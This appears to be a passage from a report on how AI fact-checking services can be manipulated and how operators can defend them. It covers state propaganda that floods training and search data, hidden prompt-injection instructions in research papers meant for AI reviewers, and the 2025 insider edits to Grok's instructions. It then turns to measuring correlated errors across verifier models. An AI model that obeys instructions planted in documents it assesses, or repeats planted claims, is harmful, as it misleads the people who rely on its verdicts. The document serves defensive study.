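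They also criticise the NewsGuard audit for publishing neither its full list of questions nor its coding rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. The separate figure of 48.2% suggests that NewsGuard tried to separate the two groups, though outsiders can't check how it classified the answers. NewsGuard also sells data for filtering out false claims, so it benefits when the problem looks serious. The rival study is limited too, because its 416 answers cover only 13 questions. It also mostly counted links, so it could detect what the chatbots retrieved but little of what they had absorbed in training.

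The two explanations are partly compatible. Guerra and colleagues filled their voids deliberately and it worked, so a void can be the reason that a planted page succeeds. The explanations conflict over Pravda's importance, and a later NewsGuard audit supports the sceptics on that point. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, reports that by May some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same false stories from other unreliable pages. She takes this as proof that a story can saturate the web, but it also means that the chatbots did not need Pravda to get those stories wrong.

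### The NPR and NewsGuard test

The chatbots of summer 2026 did better. In the test Huo describes, NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the falsehood was true, and they put all 30 questions to the six most used chatbots in the United States. Every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time.

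The AI summaries above search results did so less often, but still in most cases. Google's summaries usually succeeded and Bing's usually failed, with DuckDuckGo's in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on few cases.

NPR also compared the AI tools with ordinary lists of links, counting only complete failures to challenge a falsehood. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one sound link among nine bad ones counted as a success. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots, though less often than the summaries.

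Some chatbot answers were partly right. Meta AI accepted a story that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the story. NPR counted answers like this as failures. Google objected to that method and called the questions rare, but such questions make up a larger share of what people ask chatbots to verify than of everything they ask chatbots.

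The sources probably mattered too, since Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. The test was only in English, and results in other languages may be worse. A false story that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition against their president shows how sources can affect answers. In NPR's test, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked about the story in Mandarin in a separate test, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik and Copilot cited a site from a network of 13 fake news sites.

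### Influence through training data

An operator can drop a bad page from its search results in minutes but cannot easily remove what a model learned from that page in training. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, looked for state media in FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models. Among the English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

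State media of every kind supplied less than 1% of the English pages, so the rise does not amount to a takeover. The figures also apply 2025 labels to every year, and the US government's broadcasters moved into the controlled group only in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The last sharp jump, from late 2024, happened mainly because independent outlets stopped letting automated programs copy their pages. Those outlets had reasons to protect their work, but their withdrawal left governments with a larger share of the remaining pages. State media's share is much larger in smaller languages. It supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur text and 7.8% of the Belarusian, and more than half of that state media text in each language came from controlled outlets.

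State propaganda can change what a model concludes. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. In their own retrieval test, they gave four older models articles from the claimants' state media and asked which country owned each of 251 disputed territories. The models' agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight of the 16 set-ups and rose in two. When the models read articles from all the claimants together, their answers varied less between languages but agreed with Wikipedia least.

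A developer can filter training data by website. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model trained without data from the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. Such a list can also screen search results, but it misses a lot of propaganda. *SWARM* (2026), a collection of search results that people labelled for Russian propaganda, includes 251 documents that supported a propaganda narrative but that a list of banned sites missed. Of these, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers, which no operator could sensibly ban.

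### Parties whose own documents are under assessment

A service that assesses a company's report has to read it, so the company can get its text in front of the verifier without relying on a search engine. Much of what companies and politicians do with this advantage is ordinary publicity. According to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026), companies publish product rankings that favour their own products, with chatbots in mind. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) describes a tool from Run for Something, a progressive group in the United States, that shows campaigns what chatbots include and leave out about their candidates. A candidate who finds a mistake and publishes a correction helps the verifier, but one who uses a similar technique to publish twenty flattering pages under different names does not.

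A more direct method is to put instructions to the AI inside the document. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the document as one stream of text. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers, from 14 institutions, that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive review. This count doesn't measure how often such instructions succeed.

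The hardest manipulation to detect is selective reporting, which requires no false statements. For example, a water company that took twelve samples can submit only the nine that passed. Every number in its report is true, so a verifier that checks only the report will find nothing wrong. The verifier can guard against this by asking the laboratory how many samples the company took.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

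Insiders can change the instructions that the model receives before every question, so they do not need to plant anything. The best-documented public example is Grok in 2025.

In February, users who got Grok to display its instructions found an instruction to ignore all sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, which Musk owns, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and xAI removed it. Of the year's changes, this one should worry a verification service most, because a rule about which sources to ignore can reverse a verdict while the answer and its citations still look normal. Users discovered it only because Grok would show its instructions, which many services try to prevent.

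For some hours on 14 May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and television. Arab News notes that Musk had earlier accused the country's leaders, without foundation, of "openly pushing for genocide" against its white population. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and altered Grok's instructions so that it would give a particular response on a political subject. The company did not name the person, but promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock.

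Those measures did not prevent the third episode. In early July, a new line in the published instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line and apologised, but mainly blamed a software update that had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. The published line may therefore not have been the main cause. Publication did let outsiders see the new wording and when it was added, whereas in February they had to coax the wording out of Grok.

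xAI said that individuals acting without permission made the February and May changes. Nobody has suggested that anyone acted without permission in July. An owner can also influence a verifier without changing its instructions. Musk publicly rebuked Grok for citing Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog that he was suing, telling it "Your sourcing is terrible". When xAI released Grok 4 in July, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's own opinions before answering a contested question. xAI explained that the model had searched for the company's view when asked what it thought, and the company changed the instructions again.

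### Governments

A government can use the other attackers' methods on a larger scale, and it can also pass laws. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, argues that authoritarian states increasingly want to control verification itself. They began with human fact-checking. Russia supports War on Fakes and the Global Fact-Checking Network, which use the language of fact-checking to endorse official accounts and dismiss others. People linked to the Iranian government used AI-altered pictures of protests as evidence that the protests were staged.

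Asmolov thinks AI makes such control easier because it moves judgement from many people who argue in public into a system whose workings outsiders cannot see. He connects this with "AI sovereignty", the idea that a state should control the AI its people use. The BRICS countries, which include Russia, China and India, called for national models in 2024 and 2025, and Russia has begun drafting a ban on Western ones such as ChatGPT. If each state builds its own version of events into its model, people in different countries will no longer share a set of facts to argue from.

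Asmolov cites journalists' tests in which the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT avoided questions about the war in Ukraine, and in which Russian and Chinese models each restricted discussion of the other country's politics. Mediaweek (*Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users*, 2026) reports an audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time. There is less evidence of AI-run state fact-checking. The head of the Russian state news agency TASS has said that the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI, but Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not proof.

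A national verifier would add to the variety of verifiers worldwide, but it could still be a single point of failure for people in that country if the government bans its rivals. Russians who could still open ChatGPT, for example, could check the official answer against it.

Asmolov proposes that AI systems stop ruling on truth in bitter political conflicts and instead set out competing interpretations, while keeping verified facts separate from what people dispute. He says the idea is untested and that systems using it must not treat all claims as equal. That condition may be hard to meet. In the Pravda study, about a third of the answers that cited the network without endorsing its claims presented those claims as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes a fabrication look like an opinion. Readers who want to know whether the town's water passed its test need the result rather than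 a range of perspectives.

### Counting sources by origin

An operator's most effective defence against a flood of articles is to count the original sources of the information instead of the pages that repeat it.

Suppose the town's water company issues a press release saying that last week's samples all passed. By evening, a search finds ten articles reporting this. Six print the release almost word for word, two summarise one of those six, and another credits a news agency that quoted the release. The tenth names no source, but it gives the same wrong sampling date as the release. A shared mistake is good evidence of copying, as it was in the logarithm tables. None of the ten reporters spoke to the laboratory, so the verifier counts the company as the only source.

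Suppose the verifier starts at even odds that the water passed, and the company is three times as likely to issue such a release if the water passed as if it failed. The release then makes the odds 3 to 1 that the water passed. A verifier that treats the ten articles as independent multiplies the odds by three ten times and arrives at 59,049 to 1.

| Evidence | Sources counted | Odds that the water passed | Probability |
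|---|---|---|---|
| Ten articles, each counted separately | 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |
| The same ten articles, traced to the release | 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The release and the laboratory's own report | 2 | 60 to 1 | 98% |

The last row assumes that a report showing a pass is 20 times as likely if the water passed as if it failed, and that the laboratory reached its result without the company's help. One call to the laboratory provides more evidence than any number of further articles.

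The method suits a network like Pravda's because, as Sadeghi explains, its sites only republish state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The method therefore counts a handful of origins instead of 150 sites, and new sites don't raise the count. It also works when a respectable newspaper repeats the story, which a list of banned sites would miss.

Tracing takes extra searches and time on every claim. It can miss copying when a propagandist has AI rewrite an article so thoroughly that no shared wording remains, and it can mistake independent reports for copies when two reporters at the same council meeting quote the same sentence. The number of origins also doesn't measure quality, since a news agency with a reporter in the laboratory is a single origin and a good one. Tracing cannot help when there is only one planted page, because that page already counts as one origin.

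### Checking quotations and containing instructions

A service can require its verifier to support each finding with an exact quotation, and use ordinary software to search the saved page for those words. The search costs almost nothing to run, and no text on the page can manipulate the software into a different answer. It stops invented quotations and forces the model to point to a specific passage. This check is needed because AI systems do make unsupported claims. Huo cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. An exact search will wrongly reject some translations and badly scanned documents, and it does not show whether a quotation is out of context or whether what the page says is true.

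Instructions hidden in a document need a different defence. The operator can have one model read the document and return only fixed items, such as a quotation, a date and whether the passage supports the claim. A second model, which never sees the document, weighs these items. An instruction to approve the report then has no obvious way to reach the second model, although it might still lead the first to pick a flattering passage. Comparing the document's underlying text with what a human reader would see on the page also exposes concealed writing. Splitting the work requires a second model call and loses some context, because the second model cannot notice anything the fixed items leave out. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents also helps, but does not guarantee that it will ignore them. None of these measures protects against false claims in a document.

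### Withholding a verdict on thin evidence

Counting origins is more useful when a low count has consequences. An operator could withhold a verdict on a new claim until two independent origins support the same conclusion, at least one of them with direct access to the facts. That rule would have applied to every void that Guerra and colleagues filled with a single page. An attacker could respond by planting two pages that look unrelated, but this takes more work and creates a link that the tracing step might find.

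NewsGuard's yearly audits give a rough idea of what is lost when chatbots decline to answer. In August 2024 the ten chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions and repeated falsehoods in 18%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which leaves about 51% correct. A year later they answered every question and gave false answers to 35%, as NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) also reports, so about 65% must have been correct. As refusals fell by 31 percentage points, correct answers rose by roughly 14 points and false ones by 17. On those numbers, declining to answer was the better policy if a false answer does at least four-fifths as much harm as a correct one does good. The claims and the models changed between the two audits, so the split is only indicative.

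The rule also delays true stories that begin with one witness, such as an employee who reveals the failed water test. And it helps an attacker who wants to keep people unsure. A service can reduce both problems by reporting what it found without ruling on it. For example, it can say that the company claims the samples passed and that nobody else has confirmed this. It should also say when it will check again.

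### Approving and recording changes

The basic protection against insiders is that no one person can change the instructions, the list of blocked sources or the model. The software that deploys changes has to refuse any change that lacks a second person's approval, because a policy alone is not enough, as xAI's review process shows. Before approving a change, the second person can run the known-answer questions on the old and new versions. This comparison might have exposed the February line if some of the questions had concerned Musk. Requiring a second approval slows urgent repairs, so operators usually let one person restore an earlier approved version immediately but not introduce a new one.

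Requiring two approvals does not restrain an owner who employs both approvers, so restraining the owner takes a record outside the owner's control. The operator can publish each change to the instructions with its date and reason, and outsiders can keep copies. If the operator worries that publishing the full instructions may help attackers find weak points, it can first publish a fingerprint of the text, which is a short code that changes if even one character changes, and release the text some months later. Anyone can then check the released text against the fingerprint to confirm that it is the text the operator committed to at the time.

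The record has to include everything that shapes a verdict. A list of blocked sources or a filter on search results can have the same effect as the February line, and an operator could leave either out of a file labelled "instructions". Outsiders who ask the service the same questions every day can at least notice when its verdicts change but the record shows no change.

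## Measuring whether different verifiers make the same mistakes

Asking a second AI service to check the first is useful only if the second would have avoided the first one's mistake, and services with different brand names can still make the same mistakes. Suppose the county librarians are now considering five services and want to know how many independent opinions they would get. They can learn part of the answer by tracing what the services are built from, but to learn the rest they have to test all five on the same claims.

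### Tracing what the services share

The librarians make a table with a row for each service and columns for its operator, base model, search index and main sources. They fill it in from technical documentation, terms of service, the lists of subcontractors that many companies publish, and the operators' answers to their questions. When an operator won't name its supplier, they write "unknown" and do the later calculations twice, once assuming the service shares a supplier with the others and once assuming it doesn't.

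They then calculate a concentration index for each column by squaring each supplier's share of use and adding the squares, as economists do to measure market concentration. The index equals the chance that two randomly chosen requests depend on the same supplier, so it ranges from near zero with many small suppliers to one with a single supplier. Suppose each of the five services has a fifth of all use, three run on the same model, and four use the same search index.

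| What is counted | Shares of use | Concentration index | Equally large suppliers that would give the same index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brands | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.20 | 5 |
| Base models | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Search indexes | 80%, 20% | 0.68 | 1.5 |

Two of the five services picked at random have a 30% chance of using the same model and a 60% chance of using the same search index, even though all five have different brands. If the index that four of them share drops the laboratory's website, those four lose the best evidence about the town's water at the same time.

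Sources are harder to put in a table because they change with every claim. The librarians can take a sample of claims, compare the pages the services cite for each one, and trace those pages to their origins. Five services that cite five newspapers may all be relying on one press release.

Shared errors can reveal a connection between models that published descriptions omit. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions. On those questions they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, differing on only about four of some 3,100. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched about a third of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly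 stated link between the two models. Shared errors also exposed copying in the logarithm tables, and here they suggest a common origin, though they don't show what it was.

The concentration index doesn't measure how often a shared component causes mistakes, and a search index that almost never fails does little harm even if every service uses it. A low concentration index also doesn't prove that the services are independent. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, so two services that share nothing in the librarians' table may still have learned the same misconception.

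### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem that gives precise conditions under which several opinions are better than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. In the theorem, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

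If each verifier is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 99.9% of the time.

Independence is the condition that usually fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes can have common causes, such as the same witness reports or methods of reasoning, even if the voters never influence one another. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. The librarians' five services don't consult one another about the town's water, but all of them may find the failed test from 2019 and mistake it for last week's.

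Mathematicians can partly repair the theorem by treating claims with good evidence separately from claims with misleading evidence. Once the evidence is fixed, the remaining errors may well be independent. But when the evidence is misleading, each verifier is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Suppose the evidence is good for 90% of claims, and each verifier is right on 95% of those. For the other 10%, the evidence is misleading and each verifier is right only 30% of the time.

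| Verifiers voting | Right when the evidence is sound | Right when it misleads | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| 9 | almost 100% | 9.9% | 91.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Going from one verifier to three helps because the verifiers correct one another's occasional mistakes. Verifiers added after that mostly outvote the few that weren't fooled by the misleading evidence, and nine do slightly worse than three.

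### Programs written in isolation

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before people used AI to check facts. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system uses the majority's output. By the 1980s, engineers were using a simpler form in aircraft controls and railway signalling, with two programs and a safe response if they disagreed. The case for N-version programming depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail on different inputs.

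*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification for a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program.

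Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Using programmers from two universities did not separate the errors, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. In one, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. In another, programmers checking whether three points lay on a straight line forgot one of the possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that capable people working alone go wrong in the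 same places. They did not blame the specification, which earlier users had helped to correct.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and its designers replied in a separate paper (Knight and Leveson, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*). The original claim, which covered one small program, was only that a multi-version system may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts. The method could still be useful even if that is true.

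A recent repeat with AI supports both parts of that claim. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents running 23 different models and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. For about two-thirds of all possible trios, the majority vote never failed.

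Correlated errors therefore make extra verifiers less useful, but not necessarily useless. The size of this effect has to be measured, and results for programs that fail a few hundred times in a million may not apply to verifiers that are wrong on one claim in twenty.

### Calculating the effective number of votes

To measure how far errors overlap, the librarians give every service the same items with known answers and record a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one. They can't use the services' rate of agreement instead, since two independent verifiers that are each right on 95% of yes-or-no claims will agree on 90.5% of them, almost always because both are right.

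Suppose two services are each wrong on 40 of 400 claims, or 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four of the same claims, but the librarians find sixteen such claims. The correlation between the two services' errors, written φ (phi), is the observed rate of joint errors minus the rate expected by chance, divided by a term that depends on the two error rates. Here it is (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or 0.33. A value of zero means the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and a value of one means the services are wrong on exactly the same claims.

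For a panel of k verifiers, the librarians average φ over all the pairs and calculate the effective number of votes, which is how many fully independent verifiers would carry the same information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing ten people from one household reveals less about a city than interviewing ten strangers. Averaging k independent measurements divides their variance by k. When every pair of measurements has correlation φ, averaging divides the variance by only k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), so the k measurements count as that many independent ones.

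With nine verifiers and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.128, or 2.18 votes. As the number of verifiers, k, grows, the result approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6, so even a hundred verifiers with the same average correlation would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

### The "Nine Judges" study

Those figures are measurements from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, where a family is a group of models that share a developer or a base model. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout from Meta, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

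Each model read pairs of short sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people beforehand, and Kohli took the most common human label as the correct answer. The sample contained equal numbers of pairs on which people had disagreed little, moderately and a lot. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

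A majority vote of all nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. To see how well independent judges would have done, Kohli estimated each model's typical mistakes at three levels of difficulty and simulated panels in which the models voted independently. The simulated panels were right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real one.

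The loss arose because the models often made mistakes on the same pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. They all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Unanimity was still somewhat informative, since the panel's accuracy fell to 63% when at least one model dissented.

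Kohli tried to reduce the problem by rewording the instructions, changing the order of the labels and adding some randomness to the models' answers, but the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step also didn't help, and lowered it to 1.94. The effective number was between 1.99 and 2.48 on two other collections of sentence pairs and a test of which of two chatbot replies was better. On all three of those tests, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although identifying that model required already having the correct answers.

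Panels of people did better, with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The estimate was based on a sample of ten human labels per pair and treated the people as interchangeable.

An average also hides differences between pairs of models. The correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout was only 0.161, so those two alone were worth 1.72 votes. Adding the other seven models raised the total by less than half a vote.

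Some sentence pairs in the study have no clear answer, so a model marked wrong for siding with a large human minority is not obviously mistaken. Of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

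The larger gap is between this task and fact-checking, because the models judged sentences they were given and didn't have to search for evidence or weigh sources. In a news check, a shared search index could raise the correlation, while finding different evidence could lower it. Kohli notes that all four tests were classification or preference tasks and that another panel could give a different figure. The librarians can reuse the method, but they shouldn't assume their own five services are worth about two votes.

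Results from forecasting suggest that the problem also occurs outside judging sentences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

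### When both verifiers accept a false claim

The effective number of votes treats all errors alike. The librarians worry most about false agreement, in which two verifiers accept the same false claim, because then neither objects and nobody looks further.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each verifier wrongly accepts, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between those errors. Then:

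false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The overlap between two verifiers' errors is the overlap that chance alone would produce plus the extra overlap from correlated errors. Each verifier's error rate, p, must be measured on false claims only. A verifier that rejects many true claims may therefore have a low p and still perform poorly.

Suppose one verifier accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, the share of false claims that both accept is 0.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the second part of the formula adds about 2.0 percentage points, and that share rises to 2.5%, five times as much. It cannot exceed 5%, because the better verifier accepts only 5% of false claims.

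| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept, per 1,000 | Share of the better verifier's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second verifier misses about half of the first one's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured something similar by testing 15 models with public weights, from five families, on up to five collections of true and false statements. On average, the less accurate model in a pair exposed only about two-fifths of the other's errors.

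Those measurements used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a true-or-false judgement from a model's internal activity. The researchers also compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers, adjusted so that both accepted the same share of claims. False agreement was 9.1% for the probes and 13.3% for the answers. The probes did better because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

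The formula implies that accuracy can matter more than independence. If two verifiers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept 8.8% of false claims. If each accepts only 5%, both will accept just 3.1%, even with a higher correlation of 0.6.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

The formula needs error rates, which have to be measured on claims with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't need known answers. The tester asks each verifier about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. In one of their examples, the two claims are that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A verifier that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and the tester doesn't need to know which. If two verifiers each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim.

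Suppose the librarians try 100 such pairs on two services. Both services accept the false statement in ten pairs, and in six of those ten they also both accept the true one. The librarians don't know which statements are true, but they can see that both services accepted both statements in six pairs. They can conclude that the services agree on a false statement in at least 6% of pairs, though the real figure is 10%.

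In the other four pairs, both services accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. These shared flips are consistent, so no amount of further unlabelled testing can distinguish them from correct answers without some assumption about which statements are true. The librarians can only say that the rate of shared flips is no higher than the share of pairs in which both services accept the same statement, and for good services that is nearly all pairs.

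How much the check catches depends on why the verifiers err. On the four collections where Gorbett and colleagues could form opposites, it caught 71% to 98% of the false agreement between the models' own answers. Many of the models tended to answer "yes" to everything, which produces contradictions. After the researchers corrected for this, the check caught 30% to 78%. A model that has learned to answer opposites consistently would almost never contradict itself, however often it was wrong. Finding no shared contradictions is therefore very weak evidence that there is no problem, although a high count does prove there is one.

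The tester also has to write the pairs carefully, because the guarantee holds only if exactly one statement in each pair is true. "The company tested the water on Monday" and "The company tested the water on Tuesday" could both be true, and a service that correctly accepted both would then appear to have made a mistake. It is safer to pair the first statement with "The company did not test the water on Monday".

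### Whether a different model family helps

A buyer who can't measure the correlation between verifiers' errors will often choose a second verifier from a different company. The evidence suggests this helps less than expected.

Kim and colleagues have the broadest data. Besides the 71 models already mentioned, they examined 349 models on a separate set of 12,032 questions. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third expected by chance. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

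Two models were more likely to make matching errors if they shared a developer, but also if both were accurate. In the group of 71, the errors of two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than those of other pairs. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their errors matched about 13 points more often. In the group of 349, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture a further 8, while accuracy added only 5. In both groups, the strongest models from rival companies tended to make similar mistakes, and buyers would normally shortlist these models.

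These figures describe what happens when both models are wrong, not how often that happens. Accurate models make fewer errors, so two of them can share a larger proportion of their errors and still be wrong together less often. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Two good models may choose the same nearly correct answer because it is the most plausible mistake, without sharing any particular flaw.

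Gorbett and colleagues measured joint errors directly, using two kinds of probe. With the first kind, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. With the second, it was 0.42 and 0.35. Mixing families therefore made errors less alike, but it did not consistently reduce false agreement, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second.

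Part of the reason was that two of the five families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made mixing look worse than it was. When the researchers left them out, mixing families still reduced false agreement by less than a percentage point with one kind of probe and not at all with the other. Under the formula, only about half of false agreement came from correlation, so a modest fall in correlation had little effect on the total. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer who knows only that two models come from different families knows very little about how often they falsely agree.

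Kohli's panel is consistent with this. Its two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for the rest, but the three most correlated pairs were all between models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

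A smaller study found that models from rival companies can consistently give the same wrong answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as often as chance would predict given the options each tended to choose. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, but the result for Claude Opus 4.7 could have been due to chance. When the models shared a wrong answer, each usually gave it again on most repeated attempts. Ding calls the comparison exploratory, and a few questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would make models that agreed on the correct answer appear to share an error.

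Ding's main experiment also shows why asking one model repeatedly is no substitute for asking another. GPT-4.1 answered each science question 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Most of this evidence comes from examination questions and prepared statements. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing real fact-checking, using 300 claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. In one set-up, two models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and another model, the auditor, judged what each quotation established without seeing which side it was meant to support. Software then derived a verdict or abstained. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the verdicts more accurate, or more independent of the verdicts that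 a single model reached from the same evidence. With each auditor, 77% to 81% of the verdicts were correct.

Every model in that experiment received the same packet of evidence, which removed one of the main ways real services can differ. The experiment shows that using a model from a different family to judge the evidence may achieve little, but it doesn't show whether a service with its own search index and sources would make different mistakes.

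These studies support choosing a verifier from a different model family when two candidates are otherwise equal, because this usually makes the verifiers' errors somewhat less correlated. But they don't justify assuming that verifiers from different families err independently, or accepting a less accurate verifier just to get a different family.

### Measuring the librarians' five services

No published figure covers the librarians' own services and the claims their readers bring, so the librarians have to measure shared errors themselves. They put each claim to all five services within the same hour, because a service that answers a day later may have better evidence, which would make its errors look more independent than they are. They also count abstentions separately from wrong verdicts. If all five services decline to judge a claim, readers learn nothing but are not misled.

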